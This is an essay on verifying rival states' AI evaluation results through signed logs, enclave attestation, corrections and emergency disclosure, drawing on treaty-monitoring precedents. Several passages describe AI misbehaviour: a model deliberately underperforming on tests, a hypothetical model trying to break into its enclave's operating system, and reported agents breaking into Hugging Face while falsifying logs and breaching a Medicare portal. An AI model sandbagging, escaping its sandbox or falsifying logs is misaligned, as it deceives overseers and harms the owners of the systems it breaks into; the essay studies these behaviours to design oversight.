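Delayed entries are the worst choice because they defeat the log's purpose. Commitments keep the record of the order and number of events accurate, but C can't use a result until it can read it. A and B should therefore log approvals, results and signatures openly. For disputes, they could add two commitments each quarter, whether or not there is a dispute, and open them all after round 8. Until then, a rival couldn't tell which quarters had disputes, because an empty commitment looks like a full one. C would have to accept learning about disputes late, but if a dispute changes a published result, A and B must log the correction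 openly straight away.

Mistakes in the log are also permanent. If an official accidentally put a test question into an entry, nobody could remove it without breaking the tree. SCITT allows services to keep only hashes, so A and B can store the documents themselves on ordinary websites. They could then take down a document that contained a secret, while its hash stayed in the log to show that it had existed. If outsiders might guess the text, the log should hold a commitment instead of a plain hash.

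### Corrections and withdrawals

Suppose A and B discover in June 2028 that a fault in the scoring code made the result of round 5 too low. They can't change entry 19, so they add new entries. First they log their approvals for a repeat run on the stored model, as for any other run. The enclave then prints 541, which puts the model in band 4 instead of band 3. The new result goes into the log with its own attestation, followed by a correction that both states sign. The correction cites entry 19 and the new result, and gives a reason from a closed list, such as "scoring fault", "leaked questions" or "hardware flaw". Free text would be risky here for the same reason as in the result. The repeat run uses 3.32 bits of the budget, and the choice of reason counts against it too.

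A withdrawal works the same way but has no new result. In both cases the original stays visible, so C can see what A and B claimed in March, when they changed their minds, and how often they do.

Under SCITT, an issuer can replace its earlier statement about a subject with a later one, and other issuers may publish conflicting statements. A and B need a stricter rule because each result belongs to both of them. Only an entry signed by both should replace a result. If A alone claims the scoring was faulty, its entry marks the result as disputed, and the number remains valid until a second check resolves the dispute.

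The inclusion proof for entry 19 stays valid after the correction because the entry is still in the log. So before C quotes a result, it must read every later entry up to the newest root with enough witness signatures. A newspaper could write "band 3, as of entry 20" so that its readers know to check later entries for changes.

If the log's own signing key is stolen, SCITT lets a service roll its record back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. A and B should forbid this, because someone could then easily erase a bad result by reporting a theft. The joint office should instead freeze the old log and start a new one, much as Sigstore does when it replaces a Rekor log. The first entry of the new log would contain the last root that the witnesses countersigned before the theft. Entries added to the old log after that root would stay readable, with a note that they may be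 forged.

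## What a jointly signed result proves to outsiders

By 8 April 2028, the log contains everything that State A and State B plan to publish about round 5: their approvals in entry 18, the attested result 531 in entry 19 and their signatures in entry 20. State C has seen neither the model nor the questions, but it can check most of this record without help from either state.

### Seven checks and what they rely on

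| Step | What C does | What C has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets A's keys from A, B's keys from B and the main key for the chip from its manufacturer | The routes by which the keys reached it |
| 2 | Recomputes the log's root, counts the witnesses' signatures and looks for later corrections | That at most two of the seven witnesses are dishonest |
| 3 | Hashes the published policy, compares the hash with the statement and uses the policy to read 531 | The hash function |
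| 4 | Checks both states' signatures, two by each | The signature methods, and that each state kept its private keys to itself |
| 5 | Checks the attestation, its certificates and its timestamp, and that it matches the statement and the enclave key in the approvals | The chip's manufacturer and design, the timestamping authority and everyone who had physical access to the server |
| 6 | Rebuilds the enclave's software from the source code and compares the measurement | Its own compiler, and its experts' reading of the code |
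| 7 | Finds its own random number in the statement and compares the commitments with those from round 4 | The hash function |

A program could do most of this in seconds, but experts have to read the policy and the source code. A journalist without experts could wait until several universities have rebuilt the software and published the same measurement. The journalist also has to trust that C did not give A and B the random number weeks before the run.

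Step 5 requires the most trust. C is in a better position than the evaluators in Google DeepMind's pilot, where Google's own services verified the attestation, but C still can't tell whether someone tampered with the chip.

If C's measurement differs from the published one, the most likely cause is a different compiler version rather than fraud. An invalid signature is more serious, and C should treat the statement as unsigned until the state concerned replaces it.

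### What C can conclude

| Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| Someone with A's private keys and someone with B's signed this statement | Yes |
| Software with the published measurement printed 531 | Yes, if the manufacturer is honest and nobody had broken the chip |
| B used the same 400 questions as in round 4 | Yes, on the same condition, because the enclave checks the commitments |
| A uses the model that took the test | Only with evidence from the computers on which A runs its model |
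| The questions are serious questions about the four domains | Only if independent experts read them or B opens a sample |
| The model can't do much better than this | Only after stronger attempts to bring out its abilities |
| A low score on this test means little danger | No |
| The model is safe | No |
| Nobody ran other tests on the model | No |

A newspaper could accurately write, "A and B agree that the model A submitted in March answered at least 20 but less than 40 per cent of B's questions correctly." The headline "A's AI is only moderately dangerous" would go too far. The model could be dangerous outside the four domains, and A may use a different model from the one it submitted. A may also have run other tests in its own laboratory, which the log would not reveal, although it would reveal a missing official run.

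*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug in the LM Evaluation Harness, a popular open-source program for testing language models. The program marked only about 70 per cent of the official solutions to a set of mathematics problems as correct. An enclave could run a program with such a bug and still produce a valid attestation. If B's scoring code had a similar bug, a model that answered 25 per cent of the questions correctly would score about 17.5 per cent and land in band 2 instead of band 3. Before round 1, A and B should therefore run B's own answer key through the scoring code inside the enclave and publish whether it gets full marks.

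### How Simmons made seismic data convincing to third parties

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, faced a similar problem in the early 1970s. They had designed seismic stations to check whether the Soviet Union was complying with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The United States had to be sure that nobody had altered the data, and the Soviet Union had to be able to read everything the stations sent, to confirm that they sent only seismic data. Gustavus Simmons, who worked on the problem there, describes the solutions in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988).

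In the first solution, from 1972, the instruments sent the data unencrypted, followed by a short code computed from the data and a secret American key. The Soviet side would receive the key later and could then confirm that the code contained no hidden message. Public-key signatures removed this delay. The United States would put a private key in the borehole with the instruments, in a package that erased the key if tampered with, and give the Soviet Union the public key.

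This would have satisfied both governments, but not a third party. Because the United States had created the private key, it could have signed invented data. The Soviet Union could therefore have dismissed a genuine recording of a secret test as an American forgery, and the United States couldn't have proved otherwise. Simmons points out that this matters if the United States wants to convince the United Nations, but not if it only wants to decide for itself whether to leave the treaty.

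His answer was to give the host, the monitor and an arbiter one signing device each. Each party builds its own device, chooses its signature method and keeps its private key secret. The devices process the data one after another. Everyone has all the public keys, but a forger would need all three private keys, so the monitor can't invent a recording. The host can't disown a genuine recording by publishing its private key, because the other two signatures remain valid. If the host and the arbiter conspire, the monitor still knows which data are genuine but may be unable to convince anyone else.

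In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, also from 1988, Simmons calls this a complete technical solution. But he assumes that the instruments work and that a cheater can only manipulate the data. A and B can't assume this, because a signed result is worthless if A connects the wrong model.

Sandia later applied the idea to a treaty with many members. In 1996, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication for multilateral agreements in general and for all critical test-ban stations. With a shared secret key, any member that could check the data could also forge it. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos also wanted commands to the stations signed and the sensors protected against tampering. Signatures also require a trustworthy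 way to create and distribute keys, as Craft points out in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*.

Signing is now routine for the test-ban organization. Host countries pay to run its auxiliary seismic stations, but the organization pays to authenticate their data, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025). It scheduled a three-day course for April 2026 to teach station operators to generate key pairs and install certificates (*Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*).

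In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties*, Crawford and Chadwick describe how an unnamed international monitoring organization began introducing signatures in 1999. A team at each station created the keys, and a minimum number of approvers had to agree before the station received a certificate. The designers considered threshold signatures, but no practical version existed for the signature method that several member states preferred, so they shared the power of approval among people instead of splitting a key.

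When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, a quarter to a third of the stations were sending signed data. The signatures worked, but even users who understood the system disliked the extra effort, and users who didn't understand it tended to find the effort excessive. If C's officials don't understand what a signature proves, they may ignore the checks or read too much into them.

### What a rival's signature adds

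If A alone published that its model was in band 1, C would suspect A of protecting itself. If B alone published that the model was in band 4, C would suspect B of trying to damage a rival. When both sign, one of them admits something against its interest, because a high band imposes new duties on A and a low band deprives B of an argument for putting pressure on A.

A and B make such an admission when they sign the complete statement in the following week, when either state could still dispute the result and ask for a second check. The advance approvals don't count as one, because both states give them before they know the result.

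How much the admission is worth depends on how real the rivalry is. Suppose A and B publish band 1, and C initially thinks it equally likely that the result is correct or false. A true rival in B's position would sign a correct low result 95 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time. B's signature would then raise C's confidence from 50 to 95 per cent. But if C sees a 30 per cent chance that B is secretly working with A and would sign anything, its confidence should rise only to:

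(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) / [(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) + (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05)] = 0.965 / 1.3 ≈ 74 per cent

Two rivals can have good reasons to collude. If A also tests B's model, each can be lenient with the other. Both may also want to persuade smaller states that no wider treaty is needed. C should therefore consider the relationship between A and B at the time of signing, and be more sceptical if they test each other's models.

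A and B could collude to mislead C without forging anything, because B could write questions that no model can answer and every check in C's procedure would still succeed. The best protection is for C to contribute part of the test. It could send the enclave 100 questions of its own, encrypted so that neither A nor B could read them, and the enclave would print a separate band for them. A would have to accept a second evaluator that might try to steer the release, so C's questions would need the same checks as B's and their own leakage account. An easier measure is to publish how a well-known public model does on B's questions, which would expose an impossible test.

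Neither measure helps if A submits a weak model. An honest B might not notice this, so B's signature is good evidence only about things B could check.

### A different model in use

The commitment in the statement identifies the model that took the test but not the model that A uses in its ministries or laboratories. To link the two, the computers running A's model could attest a commitment to the weights they have loaded. A small program in an enclave would open both commitments, compare the weights and print "same" or "different". This reveals one bit, which A and B would have to count in the leakage budget. C should choose the computers and the day at random, because A could otherwise load the tested model just for the comparison.

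Even a "same" result covers only the computers that A has declared. A model with the same weights can also do better with better tools, more time to reason or access to a specialist database. The policy should therefore require A to declare major changes of this kind and repeat the test after them.

### Questions that leaked into training

Contamination normally makes a model look better than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect on tests in which a model writes its answer instead of choosing from a list. They trained small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162.

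| Condition | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 copies | Close to that of a model without copies |
| About 100 copies | Jumps to the maximum |
| Same problems in different words | At most 0.04 per cent correct, with up to 316 copies |
| Same wording with different numbers | No correct answers, with up to 316 copies |
| More random choice of words (temperature 1 instead of 0), with 1,000 copies | Falls to about a fortieth, the level of a model without copies |

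The models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics. They had more trouble reproducing longer solutions. With 316 copies and the more random setting, accuracy fell by about 45 per cent for short solutions and almost to zero for solutions of around 400 tokens.

The threshold of 100 copies may not apply to A's model. The largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues also used only one set of problems and trained one model for each combination of size and copies. Because the models could solve almost none of the problems on their own, the experiment can't show how memorized answers combine with real ability.

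Contamination has an unusual effect here because A wants a low score. If B's questions and answers had leaked onto the internet and A had trained on them by accident, the model might be placed in too high a band. If A had obtained the questions on purpose, it could train the model to get exactly those questions wrong. To help detect both cases, B could submit a reworded version of each question at the start, and the enclave would report only whether the scores on the two versions differed by more than an agreed margin. The policy would have to exempt these pairs from the check for near-duplicates. A model that A had trained to fail on a whole topic would fail both versions, so this comparison would not reveal the training.

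A more sensitive check might use the probabilities the model assigns to each word. In the experiment, a single copy barely changed the score, but nearly all the models predicted the test text better than any model without copies could, whatever its size, according to the researchers' formula. Developers are reluctant to reveal these probabilities, but the enclave could compare them for the original and reworded questions without releasing them.

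Later training can also hide contamination. When the researchers trained heavily contaminated models on similar problems that were not in the test, the models became worse at predicting the test text. If A's score falls between two rounds, C should not assume that the model has become safer, because it may only have forgotten leaked answers.

### A model that underperforms on purpose

A and B could both sign honestly and still be wrong if the model hides what it can do. A may have trained it to do so, or it may do so without A's knowledge. The signatures and attestation would be the same as for an accurate result.

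To counter a model that hides its knowledge, the enclave could do a second run on a copy of the model, after training the copy on a few dozen solved practice questions from B. The score would probably jump if the model has the knowledge but has learned to hide it, whereas a few dozen examples could hardly supply knowledge it lacks. The enclave would print the higher of the two bands and delete the copy. The higher band is arguably the one that C should care about, because a thief or an official with access to the weights could do the same training, though A might object that the result no longer describes the model it submitted.

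This method could fail against a model whose developers had prepared it to resist such training. C might learn more from A's own staff if A let them report deliberate underperformance to an independent body without punishment.

### Stolen keys and broken chips

A stolen signing key does limited damage, because forging a complete statement also requires the other state's signature and a matching attestation. If A published its own key to cast doubt on what it had signed, the agreed rule on theft reports would protect its earlier signatures. The other evidence would be no weaker, as in Simmons's design.

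Treaty engineers also try to prevent key theft. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia monitor that signs all data where it collects them, numbers every message and destroys its private key if someone opens the case. A and B could keep their signing keys in similar devices. Numbering the signatures would also help after a theft, because a state that knows it has made 16 can spot a seventeenth. When keys change, C could borrow from a preliminary plan that Crawford and Chadwick describe. Under this plan, if a station couldn't keep using its old key until the new one had a certificate, its data wouldn't count as authenticated in the meantime.

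A broken hardware key does more damage. The timestamp on round 5 rules out a later forgery, but not one made before the timestamp. If researchers discover in 2031 that anyone with physical access to this type of chip could have forged its attestations since 2027, C can no longer infer from round 5 that the agreed software ran. The two signatures are still valid, but B probably signed because the attestation looked correct, so B may have been deceived too.

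The best remedy is to repeat the test on the stored model and questions, using hardware from another manufacturer. If the enclave again prints band 3, C can rely on that run instead. Repeating the test would use some of the leakage budget.

A monitoring network is less vulnerable to a single broken key than A and B's evaluation is. Crawford and Chadwick explain that their organization could compare many stations and several kinds of measurement, so its evidence would still be credible if somebody had compromised the signatures at a few sites. A and B have only one model, one test and usually one enclave.

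### Signatures that convince only chosen readers

A and B may sometimes want C to believe a result without giving C proof that it can show to others. For example, A might be willing to tell C that its model is in band 4, but not want newspapers to have a signed statement of that result.

A designated-verifier signature makes this possible. In effect, it proves that "either A signed this or someone with C's private key did". C knows that it didn't make the signature, so it can conclude that A did. Anyone else can't rule out that C made it. A shared secret key has the same effect, which is why Simmons couldn't use one to convince third parties.

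In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin propose that test-ban inspectors send signed readings from their tablets to a server, using signatures that only chosen readers can verify. A version for several readers would let both the organization's servers and the inspected state check the data. They argue that this could protect inspectors from blackmail. Their proposal is a conference poster, and their speed tests cover only ordinary signatures and shared keys.

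They also describe using a universal designated-verifier signature to turn a designated signature into a public one later. Cryptographers usually define that scheme as doing the reverse, in which the holder of an ordinary signature converts it into one that convinces a single reader. With the usual version, A and B could sign the statement normally, lock the original away and give C a designated copy. They could release the original if they later agreed to go public, but anyone with access to it could also leak it.

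With this kind of signature, journalists can't check the result, and C can't use it to persuade an ally or an arbitration tribunal. Because A can deny in public what it told C in private, A risks less by signing, which makes the signature less convincing as an admission against interest. A state that joins the arrangement later needs a new signature made out to it.

The restriction is also easy to undermine. The chip's attestation carries an ordinary signature that anyone can verify, so A and B would have to keep the attestation secret too, and the public log could contain only commitments. C could also get around the restriction by creating its private key inside an enclave whose software can check signatures but not make them. It could then prove to others that it hadn't forged A's signature.

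In most cases, A and B would do better to limit what they publish than who can verify it. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public Cryptographic Keys* describes the "Red Box", a treaty-monitoring device that signs data before the host reviews them. The host can black out sensitive parts, and the inspector can still confirm that the rest is authentic. A and B could similarly commit to the band and the quality digit separately, publish both commitments with ordinary signatures, and then open the quality digit to everyone but the band only to C. Everyone could then confirm that a normal run had taken place. But C could prove the band to others by passing on the opening, so this works only if A could tolerate the band becoming public.

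## Changing the release policy and disclosing in an emergency

State A and State B wrote their rules before the first round and may not want to keep all of them for two years. They might want another band, find a bug in the release program, or face a danger that nobody foresaw. Clause 12 of the checklist requires only that the policy state who can amend it and how, and that no amendment apply to earlier runs.

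### Amending the policy between rounds

The release program contains the hash of the policy. If A and B change even one cut-off, the hash changes, and so does the measurement the enclave reports. State C would reject the next result unless it already knew the new measurement. A and B therefore have to log the amendment first, in an entry that contains the new policy, the new measurement, the hash of the previous policy, a version number and both signatures.

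The version number mainly helps human readers, because two hashes don't show which policy is newer. Suppose version 2 splits band 3 at 30 per cent and renumbers the bands above it. Band 4, which meant 40 per cent or more in version 1, then means "30 to below 40 per cent", so a newspaper that quotes the band should also quote the version.

A waiting period gives C time to rebuild the software and raise objections. It also makes opportunistic amendments easier to spot. For example, if A's own tests suggest a score of 41 per cent next quarter, A might propose moving the top cut to 45 per cent. The waiting period can't prevent this if B agrees, but C will see the amendment before the result and can ask about it.

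| Change | Who has to agree | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|
| Security fix that leaves every output the same | A and B | 3 days after the log entry |
| New bands, fields or recipients | A and B | The first round at least 30 days later |
| New amendment rules or a new list of witnesses | A and B | The first round at least 90 days later |
| Stopping all further runs | A or B alone | Immediately |

The parties can show that a fix leaves the outputs unchanged by running the old and new programs on all 6,416 valid cases and comparing the results.

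The test-ban treaty also has an easier procedure for technical changes. An ordinary amendment fails if a single member votes against it, but a technical change to the protocol passes if the treaty's Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. A and B shouldn't treat silence as consent, because even a small change to the release code could reveal a secret.

### Old versions, old results and blocked fixes

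An old version is still dangerous after the parties replace it. Suppose version 1 printed exact scores, and A and B switched to bands after noticing how much B could learn by repeating questions. The old program would still run on the same chips and produce a valid attestation. Old approvals wouldn't start it, since each is tied to the key of one enclave, but a careless or corrupt official could sign a new approval for the old policy.

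A can protect itself by sending its model only to an enclave with the current measurement. The program can also read the whole log, up to the approvals for its own run, and exit if a newer version is in force. These approvals come after the amendment in the log, so the operator can't show the program a genuine log that contains the approvals but not the amendment. Version 1 has to include this check, because adding it later would create a different version.

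New rules could also expose old results. Band 3 covers 80 possible scores, from 80 to 159 correct answers. If an amendment let B rerun five old evaluations that landed in band 3, using the stored models, and see the exact scores, each could reveal another log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits, or about 32 bits in total. A had approved those runs on the understanding that B would learn only the band. For the same reason, the leakage accounts must carry over to a new version of the rules instead of restarting at zero.

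Requiring two signatures lets one side block an urgent change. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the signature library two weeks before round 6. B wants to install the fix, but A refuses, perhaps because it hopes to exploit the flaw or miss the round. If either side can stop the runs but both must agree to change the code, a disagreement leads to a missed round, which is safer than a run on flawed software.

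A could then claim to have found a new flaw every quarter. The joint office should therefore test the claim and the fix. If it finds no flaw, or if A rejects a fix that passes the tests, the quarter should count as one without A's approval, which brings A closer to the duties of band 4.

### Voting on code in Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) has a working procedure for such votes. It is open-source software for services that several organizations govern together and run in enclaves on machines that none of them has to trust. Howard, Alder and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Consortium Framework*, name Azure Confidential Ledger among the commercial services that use it. The members' rules are themselves a program, called the constitution. An update to the service's code goes through these steps:

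1. A member signs and submits a proposal, such as "allow software with this measurement".
2. The constitution's "validate" function checks that the proposal has the right form.
3. Members submit signed ballots. A ballot is a short script that votes for or against, and its vote can depend on the proposal and on the current state of the service.
4. The "resolve" function decides whether the votes are enough. By default, the proposal needs more than half of the members.
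5. The "apply" function adds the measurement to the list of permitted software and cancels other open proposals. New machines running that software can then join the service.

According to Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal*, the ledger records all proposals and votes in plain text, so an outsider could see who blocked a fix.

The default rule requires votes from more than half the members. This would suit A and B as the only two members, because both would have to agree. If they added a neutral State D as a third member, A and D could change the code without B. The constitution can prevent this by giving A and B each a veto, but the members can also vote to change the constitution, so A and B would have to require both their signatures for constitutional changes too. They would also have to add a waiting period, because a proposal passes under the default rule as soon as it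 has enough votes.

The update doesn't remove the old measurement from the list, so the members have to do that separately. Even then, the service could accept the old version again after a breakdown. If most of the machines fail at once, the members can restart the service from a single copy of the ledger, but this copy may lack the latest entries, including the one that removed the old measurement. The restarted service has a new identity, so its users can tell that something has happened. A and B should compare the list with their own copies before they approve another run.

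CCF doesn't solve the problem of the blocked fix. According to its documentation, also from Microsoft, operators who aren't members can't install security patches themselves. Operators who are members can be allowed to, but then everyone has to trust them. A and B are rivals, so they should accept the delay.

### A danger that three digits can't express

Suppose halfway through round 6, A's model stops answering B's questions and tries to break into the enclave's operating system. The unanswered questions count as wrong, and so many blanks also change the quality digit. The enclave prints 622, which means a score of 10 to below 20 per cent with reduced confidence. The dangerous model therefore gets a lower band than it would have by answering.

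This example is realistic. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

Nobody watches a sealed run, so only software inside the enclave can detect such an attempt as it happens. A might also discover a danger in its own laboratory, or B might learn of one from another source. An emergency procedure has to cover all three cases, and A and B have four main options.

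### An alarm agreed in advance

A and B can add an alarm digit to the result, with 0 for no alarm and 1 for an alarm. The alarm has a closed list of triggers, such as repeated calls to forbidden system functions or an answer that an agreed language model judges to be working instructions for a weapon. Adding the digit raises the maximum information a round can reveal from 3.32 to 4.25 bits.

Most alarms might be false. Suppose a real danger appears in one run out of 200, the detector catches it nine times out of ten, and the detector also goes off in 1 per cent of harmless runs. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

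0.005 × 0.9 / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 31 per cent

Over eight harmless rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8 per cent. If every alarm forced A to shut its model down, A would never accept the detector. An alarm should therefore lead only to a second check.

B can abuse the detector by writing questions that set it off, for instance by asking the model to write a program that attacks a network. B would then learn from the alarm something it had chosen to find out about the model. A knows the list of triggers and can train its model to avoid them. Neither A nor B would find a danger that is not on the list.

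An alarm alone also reveals a lot. In this example, it raises C's belief in a danger from 0.5 to 31 per cent. A and B may want a few days to investigate before everyone knows. The enclave could publish a commitment to the alarm digit in every round and privately give both states what they need to open it. Both would have to open it after seven days, even if the digit was 0, so that the delay doesn't reveal whether there was an alarm.

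A and B should also decide beforehand who will hear about a real alarm. In December 2004, when a tsunami killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean, the test-ban organization's members still reserved its data for verification. They let tsunami warning centres receive data on a trial basis in 2005 and approved a permanent arrangement in late 2006.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the organization's stations detected radioactive material from the plant. The organization sent the data to member states as usual, and some national institutes, including Austria's weather service, published their own estimates of how much had escaped. During the emergency, the organization also began sharing data with the IAEA and the World Health Organization. Such data expose few secrets, but an alarm about A's model would harm A's reputation and might show rivals what the model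 can do. A is therefore unlikely to agree to new recipients once an alarm has gone off.

### A sealed record and a safer substitute

Another option is the encrypted record already considered for disputes, which any two of A, B and neutral State D could open together. It would help with dangers that no list of triggers covers, but only if someone has a reason to look at it.

CCF similarly protects its ledger with a key that it splits into shares for its members. Howard and colleagues explain that the members send their shares to an enclave, which restores the key inside, so no member ever holds the whole key. A and B could do the same and have the enclave answer one agreed question about the record without showing anyone the record. CCF lets its members vote to change how many shares are needed to restore the key, but A and B should forbid such votes.

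If opening the record requires both states to agree, A can refuse when opening it matters most. If one state and D are enough, B and D could read everything A's model wrote about weapons without A's consent. Opening the record after a false alarm would do serious harm, because 400 answers of 2 kilobytes each contain 6.4 million bits, while a result contains only a few. Even a request to open the record would reveal that somebody suspects a problem.

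As in other disputes, repeating the test on the stored model is safer. For this diagnostic run, A and B would agree before round 1 on a second program that prints one of three answers: "fault in the test", "danger confirmed" or "unable to tell". This reveals at most 1.6 bits. The run works less well if the model's behaviour varies between runs, so the enclave should reuse the original run's random choices.

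A could refuse to supply the stored model. The IAEA's safeguards template deals with a similar refusal. The agency's Board may report to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that the agency can't verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board doesn't have to prove a diversion, but it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. The suspected state can't block the report on its own.

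The joint office could similarly log "unable to verify" if A doesn't supply the stored model within seven days. The entry would pressure A without describing the danger. B could abuse the rule by demanding runs that it expects A to refuse, so B should be able to demand a run after an alarm, but otherwise only once a year.

But the IAEA's procedure can take years. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, and the Board did not vote to report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. A and B need deadlines measured in days.

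### A duty to notify within a set time

The enclave can't detect what A's model does elsewhere, so A also has to tell B about serious incidents. A case from Australia in 2026 shows what can happen without a deadline. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It retrieved data that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government released to parliament:

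| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | At least 29 |
| 11 September | Staff at the responsible agency see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 4 |
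| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 4 |

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A company may well need weeks to understand an incident, but it can send a short warning first and a full report later. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to notify Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

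A deadline alone wouldn't have shortened the other delays. OpenAI found the incident only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so A should also have a duty to search its records regularly. The email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A and B should each name an official who is always on call, and A's duty to notify B should end only when B's official confirms receipt. The documents also show government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so A and B should agree on when either may go public.

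Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations in November. One is that officials consider time-bound reporting, but the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

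The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but its rules are still unclear. In the September 2026 announcements, the White House refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House gave no start date, and it remained open which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

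The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. A general promise to cooperate doesn't settle which incidents count as serious.

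Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about the likely threshold for a notification. The consultant Paul Triolo expected one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare incident would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo added that both countries would first need laws requiring companies to report incidents to their own governments.

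A can get around a notification duty by deciding that an incident isn't serious or by recording it late. The deadline should therefore start when any employee or automated system first records the event. B could use follow-up questions to learn about A's model, so the first notice should be a form with fixed options for the type of incident, whether it is still going on and what B should do to protect itself. B will still learn from this form that A has lost control of something. If the notice is confidential, a false alarm does little harm, because A can withdraw it the next day. But if A sends too many false alarms, B's officials will probably stop taking the notices seriously.

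### Going public alone

If B believes a danger is urgent and A denies it, the policy could allow B to publish a fixed warning without A's consent, but only through the public log. The log entry would show when B used this power and which reason it chose from a closed list. A would have the same right. A would also receive a copy of B's warning when B publishes it, and would have 24 hours to add a reply, also in a fixed form.

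Even with the log, B's minister could phone a newspaper, but if C and the press know that every official warning has a log entry, they can treat any other claim with suspicion. B could also use the official route to put pressure on A before a negotiation, so a diagnostic run should follow every warning, and its result should be logged. If the run doesn't confirm a warning, B should need the joint office's agreement to issue another.

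A false warning can't be undone, since markets and governments may react within hours. If the detector's alarms are real only 31 per cent of the time, a public warning makes sense only if it would prevent more than about 2.2 times as much harm in a real emergency as it would cause in a false one. That makes the decision easy for a possible attack on hospitals, but probably not for a model that wrote something suspicious in a sealed enclave. The warning also reveals B's suspicion, and A may be able to work out how B learned of the danger.

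B could instead leave the agreement and then say what it likes. Nuclear treaties make leaving slow and public. A state must give three months' notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and six months' to leave the test-ban treaty, and in both cases must describe the extraordinary events that it believes have jeopardized its supreme interests. Such a description could disclose one of B's secrets, so B should only have to give a reason from a closed list.

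A and B should also state that a suspended notice of withdrawal expires, and that any later withdrawal requires the full notice period. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, on the grounds that only one day remained. The duty to keep secrets has to continue after withdrawal, because otherwise B could threaten to leave whenever it wanted to reveal something confidential.

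### Model clauses for A and B

A and B should combine the alarm digit, the diagnostic run, the duty to notify and the public warning, and do without the sealed record. The following text would replace clause 12 and add a clause 14 to the checklist:

- **12.1** A new version of this policy has a number, names the previous version and states the measurement of its release program. It takes effect after both states have signed it, the log contains it and the waiting period has ended.
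- **12.2** A new version applies only to runs that both states approve after it takes effect. The leakage accounts carry over.
- **12.3** The release program refuses to run if the log shows that a newer version is in force.
- **12.4** Either state may stop all runs with an entry in the log. The joint office tests the reason and any proposed fix within 14 days. If it finds no flaw, or if a state rejects a fix that passed the tests, any missed round counts as one without that state's approval.
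- **14.1** Every result includes a commitment to an alarm digit. Both states open it seven days after the run, whatever its value.
- **14.2** A state that records a listed incident notifies the other state's duty officer within 72 hours, or within 6 hours if the incident is still causing harm. It repeats the notice until the officer confirms receipt, and sends a full report within 30 days.
- **14.3** After an alarm, and otherwise once a year, either state may demand a diagnostic run. The other supplies its stored material within seven days. If it doesn't, the joint office logs "unable to verify".
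- **14.4** Despite clause 13, either state may log one of the fixed warnings in the annex. The other may reply in fixed form within 24 hours, and a diagnostic run follows within seven days.
- **14.5** A state may withdraw with 90 days' notice and a reason from the annex. If it suspends the notice, the notice expires. Its duties of confidentiality continue after it leaves.
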